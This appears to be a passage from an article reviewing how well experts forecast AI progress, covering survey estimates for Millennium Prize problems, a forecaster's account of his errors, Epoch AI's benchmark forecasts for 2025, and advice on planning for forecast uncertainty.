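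The largest forecasting error concerned unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve a problem as hard as the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November, also about 28 years earlier than the median estimate. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

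Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread low scores. When ability grows steadily, going from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be close to a rapid rise in its score.

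The record is less damning than it looks because most of these forecasts depended on whether the faster pace would continue, so a single wrong answer could make dozens of them too low. Other forecasts about AI have been too optimistic. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year, and there were none. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on employment or the size of the economy by now.

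Shorter-term forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also fairly close on three other tests, which covered software, AI research and computer use. The largest error was on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks and the test that mattered most to governments, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

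A planner can allow for such errors without knowing whether the next forecast will be too early or too late. If experts expect a capability in four years but could easily be wrong by a factor of two, it may arrive in two. Work on any countermeasure that takes longer than two years to build has to start now, while quick measures such as dummy trucks and new passwords can wait for better evidence.
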